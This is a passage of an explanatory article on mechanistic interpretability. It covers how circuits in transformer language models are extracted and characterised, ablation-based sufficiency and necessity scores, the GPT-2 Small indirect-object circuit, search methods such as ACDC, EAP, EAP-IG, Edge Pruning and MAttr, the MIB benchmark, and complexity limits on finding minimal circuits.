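# Extracting sparse circuits from neural networks, and explaining what they do

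## What it means to extract a circuit and to characterise it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the numbers that the model's behaviour depends on. Nobody writes down the steps the trained model follows to close a bracket or pick the right name, and reading the weights does not reveal them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover these steps. Much of its work concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour.

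Studying a circuit involves two tasks. Extraction, also called discovery or localisation, means finding which parts of the network belong to the circuit. Characterisation, often called explanation or functional interpretation, means stating what each part computes and how the parts together produce the behaviour. Researchers may know which parts to disable to stop a behaviour and still not know what those parts compute.

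Researchers often define the two tasks together. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes circuit studies as localising a circuit and interpreting it as an algorithm that people can understand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split the work into three steps, in which researchers decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and then test those hypotheses. Decomposition comes before extraction, because researchers have to decide what counts as a part before they can select among the parts.

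### The transformer as a computation graph

Most current language models are transformers. For every token of the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list twice. If h is the stream on entering a layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn is the layer's attention block, MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is its second block, and h″ passes to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll these equations through all the layers. The stream at any depth then equals the input's initial encoding plus the sum of everything the earlier blocks have added. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

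An attention block consists of several heads that move information between tokens in parallel. Each head computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including that one. The match between the query and each key sets a weight, and the head adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's format. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

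A computation graph represents a model's computation as nodes joined by edges that carry information. Components communicate only by adding their outputs to the residual stream, so each component's input is a sum over the outputs of all earlier ones, and the graph can have an edge from each component to every later one. The nodes can be fine or coarse. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets the user choose neurons, attention heads or something else.

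A circuit is a subgraph of that graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse subset of components or connections that, when kept, recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task under a stated intervention and evaluation procedure. This definition does not cover what the components compute.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and transcoders

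Most neurons are hard to describe, which is a problem for using them as the smallest nodes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (directions in its activations that each correspond to some concept) than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed this idea by training small networks on synthetic data and studying cases such as five features stored in two dimensions.

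When a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must represent several features. This works because few features are active at once, so those that share neurons rarely interfere with each other, and the network can tolerate a little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) requires the number of active features to be much smaller than the number of neurons, and the number of neurons to be much smaller than the total number of features.

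Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemanticity poses the same practical difficulty whatever causes it, and the difficulty extends to attention heads, which Sharkey and colleagues also describe as polysemantic. A description of what a head does in one circuit may therefore fail on other kinds of text.

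One response to this is a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP that is trained to compute the same output using a much longer list of features, few of which are active on any one input. From the MLP's input h it computes feature activations z = σ(W₁h + b₁), where σ is a nonlinear function, and then an output W₂z + b₂. Training minimises the squared error between this output and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on the size of z that drives most of its entries to zero. The features that remain active are usually easier to label than neurons, and they can serve as the nodes of an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. However, a transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces. Barez and colleagues report a test on an 18-layer model in which cross-layer transcoders, a more elaborate kind, replaced all the MLPs. The altered model's top prediction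 matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

### Ablation, sufficiency and necessity

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it. They replace its activation with another value while the model runs and see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Patching sets it to the value it takes on another chosen input, such as the same sentence with different names.

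Zero ablation can do damage that has little to do with the task, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may depend on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what is constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For example, if a model completes a sentence with a person's name, the circuit found with zero ablation includes the components that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name preserves that information, so the circuit includes only the components that determine which name.

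Two scores summarise most ablation tests of a circuit. Write m for the model's score on the task, M for the full model, C for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, M∖C for the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. Then

sufficiency = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

necessity = 1 − (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit is left intact, and necessity is the share that disappears when only the circuit is ablated. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls the first formula faithfulness and also applies it to everything outside the circuit, which gives the fraction in the second formula. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a separate track for locating circuits, uses the same ratio. However, the survey by Barez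 and colleagues defines both scores without subtracting m(∅), so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

### An invented example: closing a quotation

In this invented example, a small model closes quotations correctly. A researcher writes a few hundred prompts that each stop where a quotation should end. Half open with a double quotation mark and half with a single one. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a candidate token before turning scores into probabilities. The task score is the logit of the right closing mark minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the prompts. A search returns a circuit of two nodes, an early neuron that is active on quotation marks and a later head that attends from the end of the prompt back to a quotation mark.

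| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0.4 |
| Only the circuit kept | 3.6 |
| Only the circuit ablated | 0.5 |

Sufficiency is (3.6 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4), so the circuit recovers 89% of the behaviour. Necessity is 1 − (0.5 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4), so ablating the circuit removes 97% of it. Without subtracting the 0.4 baseline, the same measurements would give 90% and 87.5%. As an extraction, this is a very good result.

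The head might copy the opening quotation mark, or it might copy the latest one. Every prompt in the test contains exactly one quotation mark, so the opening mark is also the latest, and the two roles imply the same output on every prompt and under every ablation in the table. More prompts of this sort or a better search would not distinguish between them.

A double-quoted string with an apostrophe in it would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the prompt is `"it's late` and the model uses the same token for apostrophes and single quotation marks. The model should close the string with a double mark if the head copies the opening mark, but with a single mark, which is wrong, if the head copies the latest one. The two accounts have the same nodes, edges and scores, yet they predict different outputs for sentences that are common in novels.

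A characterisation can also be correct when the extracted circuit is incomplete. If the search had missed the early neuron, sufficiency would have dropped, but a correct description of what the head does in the full model would still have been correct.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. One of their tasks was to close a string with the matching quotation mark. Their learned pruning procedure led to a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges for this task, though they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". An early MLP produces two signals, one that is positive on either kind of opening mark and one that is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to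 the end of the string. The researchers worked out what each node does themselves, spending about a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted, and used patching to check their descriptions.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The right name has a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

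Wang and colleagues found the circuit with path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct paths from that head to a chosen target, leaving the other heads' influence as it was. A large change in the score meant the connection mattered. They started at the model's output and worked backwards. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

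Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act directly on the output in favour of the right name, and two (10.7 and 11.10) act against it. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act on the queries of the first three. Another four (0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9) act on the values of the previous four, and three (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act on their keys. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 act on the keys of 5.5 and 6.9. Finally, Wang and colleagues knocked out 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added the eight of these with the largest effect (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9), which brought the circuit to 26 heads.

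So far this is a list of locations. The roles came from further experiments, of uneven strength.

| Heads | Role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers: copy the name they attend to into the prediction | Copy score above 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers: push down the name they attend to | Negative copy score of 98%, against 12% for an average head |
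| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition: turn the name movers away from the repeated name | Name movers attend more to the repeated name after patching of all four |
| 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Duplicate-token: signal that a name has occurred before | Attention patterns, including on random tokens; no analysis of the weights |
| 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Induction: supply the same signal by another route | Standard induction tests for 5.5 and 6.9; weaker attention patterns for 5.8 and 5.9 |
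| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token: pass information about a token to the next position | Highest scores of all heads for attending to the previous token, on random text |
| The eight late additions | Backup name movers: take over when the name movers fail | Close resemblance to name movers in four of the eight |

The copy score in the first row is a direct test of the proposed function. Wang and colleagues fed a name through the weights that determine what a head writes, as though the head attended only to that name, and counted how often the name was among the top five predictions. The output of the S-inhibition heads carries two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. By inverting each signal separately, Wang and colleagues could approximate the model's score as 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the identity signal, where 1 stands for an original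 signal, −1 for an inverted one and 0 for an identity signal from an unrelated name.

Other roles are closer to labels. Wang and colleagues did not have time to run checks they thought necessary for the duplicate-token and induction heads. They also report that they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The label "backup name mover" covers at least three patterns of behaviour.

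When everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the average score falls from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retains 87% of it. Miller and colleagues later found that other reasonable ways of running the same test give results from below 0% to above 100%. Whatever the right figure is, it measures how much of the score the chosen heads preserve. It doesn't test the descriptions of what those heads do, so swapping the labels of the name movers and the induction heads would leave it unchanged.

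Wang and colleagues alternated between extracting the circuit and characterising it. Working back from the output, they characterised the heads they found at each step before looking for the next ones. They searched for heads acting on the name movers' queries partly because they had already concluded that the name movers' values simply copy, and they might have searched elsewhere had they concluded something different.

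### Two ambiguous words

"Sparse" has three meanings in this literature. A circuit is sparse when it has few nodes, as when 26 heads account for most of a behaviour. Activations are sparse when few features are active on a given input, a property that a transcoder's penalty enforces. A network is sparse when few of its weights are nonzero, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

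A model can have some of these properties without the others. GPT-2 Small has a small indirect-object circuit but ordinary dense weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that in such a model a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The "sparse feature circuits" of Marks and colleagues have few nodes, and each node is a feature that is rarely active, but the underlying model is dense. The properties are still related. Gao and colleagues found circuits roughly 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in dense models with a similar training loss.

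"Hierarchical" can describe a method of search or a function built out of subfunctions. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) uses a hierarchical search. It repeatedly merges the nodes of a graph into larger supernodes until a coarse graph remains, then searches for a circuit through these levels instead of testing every subset of nodes. The indirect-object algorithm is a hierarchical function, with subfunctions that find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. A hierarchical search does not guarantee that the circuit it finds computes a hierarchical function, because the clustering groups nodes by how they connect, and strongly connected nodes need not share an identifiable function.

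### Four views of how the tasks relate

Researchers disagree about the order of these steps. Many extract first: an algorithm such as ACDC removes edges that barely affect the output, and people then interpret the small subgraph that remains. Others keep that order but argue that it will scale to large models only if the search works from coarse groups down to fine features. A third group thinks searching is premature while the nodes are uninterpretable, so transcoders or weight-sparse training must come first. A fourth holds that location and function have to be found together. *S^3martCirc* (2026) does this by alternating between optimising how much a component matters and what role it plays. Which view is right depends on whether an extracted circuit is the only one that fits the evidence, whether the roles assigned to its parts can be tested and shown to be wrong, and how much description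 a practical use needs.

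## The view that extraction comes first: searching for a small subgraph

The most common way to study a circuit is to find all of it first and explain it afterwards. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that researchers had been following by hand. The researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, pick a metric and decide what the nodes of the graph will be. Then they patch one connection after another and discard those that make little difference. Once a small subgraph is left, they form and test hypotheses about what each node does. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching and left the explaining to people. Much of the later work has kept this division, although AI agents now do some of the explaining.

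### The case for searching first

The main argument for extracting first is that an extraction is much easier to score than a written explanation. A program can calculate a circuit's sufficiency without any account of what the circuit computes, so researchers can compare search algorithms on the same task and run the best one on a behaviour that nobody has studied before.

Extraction also leaves far less to explain. One behaviour Conmy and colleagues tested was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. Their algorithm kept 68 of the graph's roughly 32,000 edges, or about 0.2%. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the extracted subgraph included all five types of component in their circuit.

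A third argument is that it makes sense to check a subgraph's faithfulness before anyone spends days interpreting it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, hold that faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit instead of the whole model, since an unfaithful circuit can lead to wrong conclusions about the model. An automatic search is also less exposed to the researcher's expectations, because it scores every edge by the same rule. In the indirect-object study, by contrast, what Wang and colleagues believed about the name movers influenced where they looked next.

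In practice the two stages are not fully separate. Conmy and colleagues say that researchers repeat the routine with slightly different prompts or nodes until they are satisfied with the explanation. The extraction-first view requires only that the search can run without an explanation once the prompts and nodes are fixed.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues is called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It needs a set of clean prompts that show the behaviour and a matching set of corrupted prompts that do not. Let G be the full graph and H the subgraph that remains at some point in the search. To run H, the algorithm feeds in a clean prompt, but every removed edge carries the activation it would have had on the corrupted prompt. The algorithm then measures how far H's predictions are from G's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

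D(G‖H) = Σ P_G(y) log( P_G(y) / P_H(y) )

where the sum runs over possible next tokens y. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The search then goes as follows.

1. Start with H equal to G, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the first node, remove one incoming edge e provisionally.
3. If D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) is below a threshold τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
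4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then go on to the next node.

ACDC is thus meant to shrink the graph as far as possible without any single removal raising the divergence by τ or more. It reruns the model on the prompts for each edge it tests. It returns one subgraph, so a researcher who wants a larger or smaller one has to choose another τ and start again.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so thousands of small losses can add up. The order of removal can matter too. If two heads can each do the same job, removing the first does little damage because the second takes over, and the second then looks indispensable. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected the result. The choice of ablation mattered more. They tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did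 badly when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced activations with zeros.

ACDC is too slow for large models, so it is now mostly a baseline for newer methods, though it still occasionally outperforms them. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that its search, which is based on the information bottleneck, recovered the hand-made circuit better than ACDC did on indirect-object identification but worse on Greater-Than.

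### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by Hanna and colleagues' count, and patching each of them separately takes as many runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate. Let L be the task metric, e_clean the activation an edge carries on the clean prompt, and e_corr its activation on the corrupted one. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

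ΔL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

This first-order Taylor approximation multiplies the distance the activation would move by the slope of the metric at the starting point. For each pair of prompts, one forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives e_corr, one forward pass on the clean prompt gives e_clean, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all edges, however many there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages the scores over the pairs, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. Since k can be changed after the edges are sorted, one run gives circuits of every size.

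EAP's estimates of patching effects are poor. When Syed and colleagues compared them with the true effects on a small model that completes Python documentation strings, the R² was only 0.27. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average. The explanation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is that recovering a circuit depends more on ranking the edges correctly than on estimating the size of each effect accurately.

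EAP fails more seriously when the slope is zero. Suppose the metric equals the smaller of e and 1, and e is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the metric is flat at e = 3, so EAP scores the edge zero and discards it.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from node u to node v as

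(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v, for k = 1, …, m

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and L is now a loss, so higher is worse. The z and z′ inside L are the two prompts' input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their tokens, and the derivative is with respect to the input of v. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which in principle makes the method five times slower than EAP. In the invented example, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and the slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest. The average slope is therefore 0.2, and the estimated change is −0.6. The true change is −1, but the method no longer misses the edge.

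On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The smaller circuits lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, and little else works without it. EAP-IG ranked that edge highly. On indirect-object identification, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

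Even exact scores have a weakness, because they treat each component in isolation. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on the indirect-object circuit. Patching the name movers as a group reduces the logit difference by only 0.14, because the backup name movers compensate. Patching the backups reduces it by 0.74. A ranking based on these numbers would put the backups above the heads that normally produce the logit difference. When the researchers also held sampled sets of later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, the effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

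### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as a training problem, which lets the edges affect one another's scores. They freeze the model's weights and give every edge from node j to node i a trainable mask z_ji between 0 and 1. Node i then receives

Σⱼ [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

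where y_j is node j's output in the current run and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, a mask of 0 patches it, and a value in between mixes the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

D(G‖C) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where C is the masked model, s is the current share of edges removed and t is the target share. The first term penalises predictions that differ from the full model's, and the other two push the masks towards the target sparsity. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep up the pressure. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each mask into a yes or a no, and the method returns the surviving subgraph. Each sparsity level needs its own training run. The method also needs more memory than EAP, because each node reads its own mixture of earlier outputs and the model can no longer add them all into one shared stream.

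Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three searches on indirect-object sentences built from 30 templates. Each method ran on one H100 GPU and had to remove about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 Small.

| Search | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
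| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

A coin toss between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning produced a useful circuit at this size. Edge Pruning's running time barely rises because Bhaskar and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed. The comparison does not include EAP-IG.

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges, on Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and False". This took 32 H100 GPUs. When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87%, compared with 89%. The two circuits share 653 edges, which on their own score 72.5% on the instruction prompts, where guessing would score about 50%. The researchers infer that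 the model relies partly on the same mechanism in both settings.

This is good evidence for the extraction-first view, because the researchers learned something about the model without explaining what any single edge does. It also shows that extracting a circuit doesn't make it easy to explain. The researchers examined one small region of the circuit and left a full description to future work, noting that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret. Removing 99.97% of the edges of a 13-billion-parameter model still leaves about a thousand to explain.

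### No role in any of the objectives

ACDC compares two sets of predictions. EAP and EAP-IG multiply a difference in activations by a slope, and Edge Pruning adds a comparison of predictions to a penalty on the number of edges. None of these calculations uses a description of what a head or an MLP computes, so changing the descriptions would not change the result. The same is true of the indirect-object circuit's 87% score.

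Supporters can reply that this is how a division of labour should work, and that a search ignoring the components' roles cannot be biased towards a preferred explanation. But such a search also does not favour components that people can describe. If two subgraphs are equally faithful and the same size, all these methods rank them equally, even if one is made of heads with a clear function and the other of heads that each do several things.

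People's ideas about the behaviour still affect the search, because people choose the corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues point out that this choice largely defines the task.

### How the MIB benchmark scores extraction

MIB's circuit track is the standard comparison of search methods. It covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt for patching. Entrants find circuits on public data, and the organisers score them on a private test set. (A separate track deals with locating individual variables.)

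The organisers do not score a single circuit. They take a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute the sufficiency ratio f at each size k. Mueller and colleagues then summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well circuits do on the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far they depart from the full model in either direction, so zero is best. Suppose a method's circuits have f = 0 over half the range of sizes and f = 2 over the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as for a method whose circuits match the model exactly at every size, but its CMD is 1, while the exact match has a CMD of 0. CMD therefore matters more to someone who wants to know how the model works.

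In the original 2025 results, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between input embeddings did best on average on both measures. Its CMD on indirect-object identification was between 0.00 and 0.04 on all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. It did less well on the harder science questions, where its CMD was 0.22. Patching each edge exactly was not reliably better. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because it takes so much computation that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples, or because the effects of single edges do not predict the effects of many edges together.

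A competition later that year brought moderate gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical search into scoring the components and selecting among them, and the entrants improved both stages. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team found that some edges help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, and discarded them. That team's CMD scores were among the best on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama its CMD was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

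### The leading methods in 2026

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report that their method is first on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Like Edge Pruning, the method (MAttr for short) learns a mask. Instead of training towards one target size, it draws a random budget k at every step and sets the mask for component i to

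αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c_k)

where sᵢ is the component's learned score, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant c_k makes the masks add up to k. The masked model then makes its prediction, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the error. Since the same scores have to work for every budget, the most important components rise to the top. One training run therefore gives a complete ranking, and the method needs no sparsity penalty.

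The size of the lead should be interpreted with caution. A circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is far larger in the circuits than in the model. Arora and colleagues themselves name two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from circuits that contain at least half the components. Their alternative measure gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. On that measure, MAttr is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

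Vaidyanathan and colleagues reran part of the comparison in October 2026 with circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. They found that MAttr led their own method, JuntaLearner, on CPR mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 over twelve combinations of model and task, while MAttr's released circuits averaged about 0.92. Neither figure is comparable with EAP-IG's much lower ones, because those came from circuits made of edges, and a circuit made of whole nodes has to count all their outgoing edges toward its size.

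JuntaLearner is designed to deal with backups. It patches sets of heads at once, learns which sets do the most damage, and gradually shrinks them to separate the heads that matter from the rest. Its training objective is therefore close to necessity, while MAttr's is close to sufficiency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much removing a circuit damages the model's other tasks. The results below cover fifteen combinations of model and task, with scores that give small circuits more weight.

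| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Necessity minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The rows for exact patching and EAP-IG rank heads by signed effect, which worked better for both than ranking by absolute size. JuntaLearner's gain over exact patching is tiny, which is a little surprising because it was built to capture what exact patching misses. But it is faster on large models, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task for Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

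No single search is best at the end of 2026. MAttr is the strongest at finding small circuits that perform a task, and JuntaLearner is better at finding heads whose removal stops one behaviour and spares others. EAP-IG no longer leads, but it takes little compute and is still widely used. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that packages these searches, recommends it as the default, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) still uses it as the baseline to match. The two new leaders learn from the model's output alone, so they take no more account of roles than the old ones did.

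### Why no method can promise the smallest circuit

A graph with 32,491 edges has 2^32,491 possible subgraphs, far too many to try, but algorithms can often solve search problems without trying every option. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether such an algorithm could exist for finding circuits. They studied plain MLPs with neurons as nodes, and distinguished circuits that must work on one specific input from circuits that must work on every possible input.

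| Question about a network | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output by itself? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits of at most u neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
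| Which circuit gives the output, and which one of its neurons breaks it when removed? | Efficient algorithm exists | Open |

Proposed answers to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nearly all computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always find an answer in a reasonable time. The first question is NP-complete. Running a proposed ten-neuron circuit on the input shows whether the output matches, but finding the ten neurons may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete version is thought to be harder still, because checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out failure on every possible input. The #P problems ask for the number of solutions, which is typically harder than finding one.

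The hard questions about sufficient circuits remain hard even when the network has few layers. No efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit that has at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one.

The last question in the table is easy because only one neuron in the circuit has to be necessary. An algorithm can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then return the last neuron deleted and the circuit as it was just before that deletion. This circuit may still contain any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal, and they suggest that ACDC often finds something interesting because it is well suited to this easier problem. That would also explain why ACDC's circuits can contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

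Researchers who take the extraction-first view can measure how faithful a circuit is on a set of prompts, but they generally cannot tell whether a much smaller circuit would be just as faithful. Learned masks and gradient scores run in reasonable time but are not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

The results describe the worst case for MLPs. Transformers contain MLPs, so Adolfi and colleagues expect searches among a transformer's neurons to be difficult too. Trained networks might still have some regular structure that makes the search easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it.

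## The view that extraction scales by working from coarse groups to fine features

ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP) and Edge Pruning usually treat whole attention heads and MLPs as the nodes of the graph. GPT-2 Small has only 156 of these, but a transcoder can learn millions of features. A graph with n nodes has about n²/2 possible edges, so scoring every edge takes far more compute as the nodes get finer. To avoid most of that work, supporters of hierarchical extraction search a coarse version of the graph first and look inside only the groups that seem to matter.

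Suppose 10,000 features are active on a set of prompts, forming about 50 million pairs. Clustering them into 100 groups of 100 leaves only 4,950 pairs of groups to score. If the search then keeps the ten most important groups, 1,000 features remain, which form about 500,000 pairs. In total, it scores about 1% as many pairs as a flat search would.

The shortcut works only if a group's score indicates whether it contains anything important. If one feature in a group makes the right answer more likely and another makes it less likely by the same amount, the group may seem to do nothing, and the search will discard both.

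A coarse stage can also make the result easier to read. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt. The researchers first found which token positions exchange information, then pruned attention heads, and then pruned edges. They could have pruned edges from the start, but they thought this might leave less systematic patterns. Starting with positions let them interpret all the edges between two positions together.

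### How an attribution graph is built

Hierarchical searches at the level of features start from an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one for a single prompt. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, then

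a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

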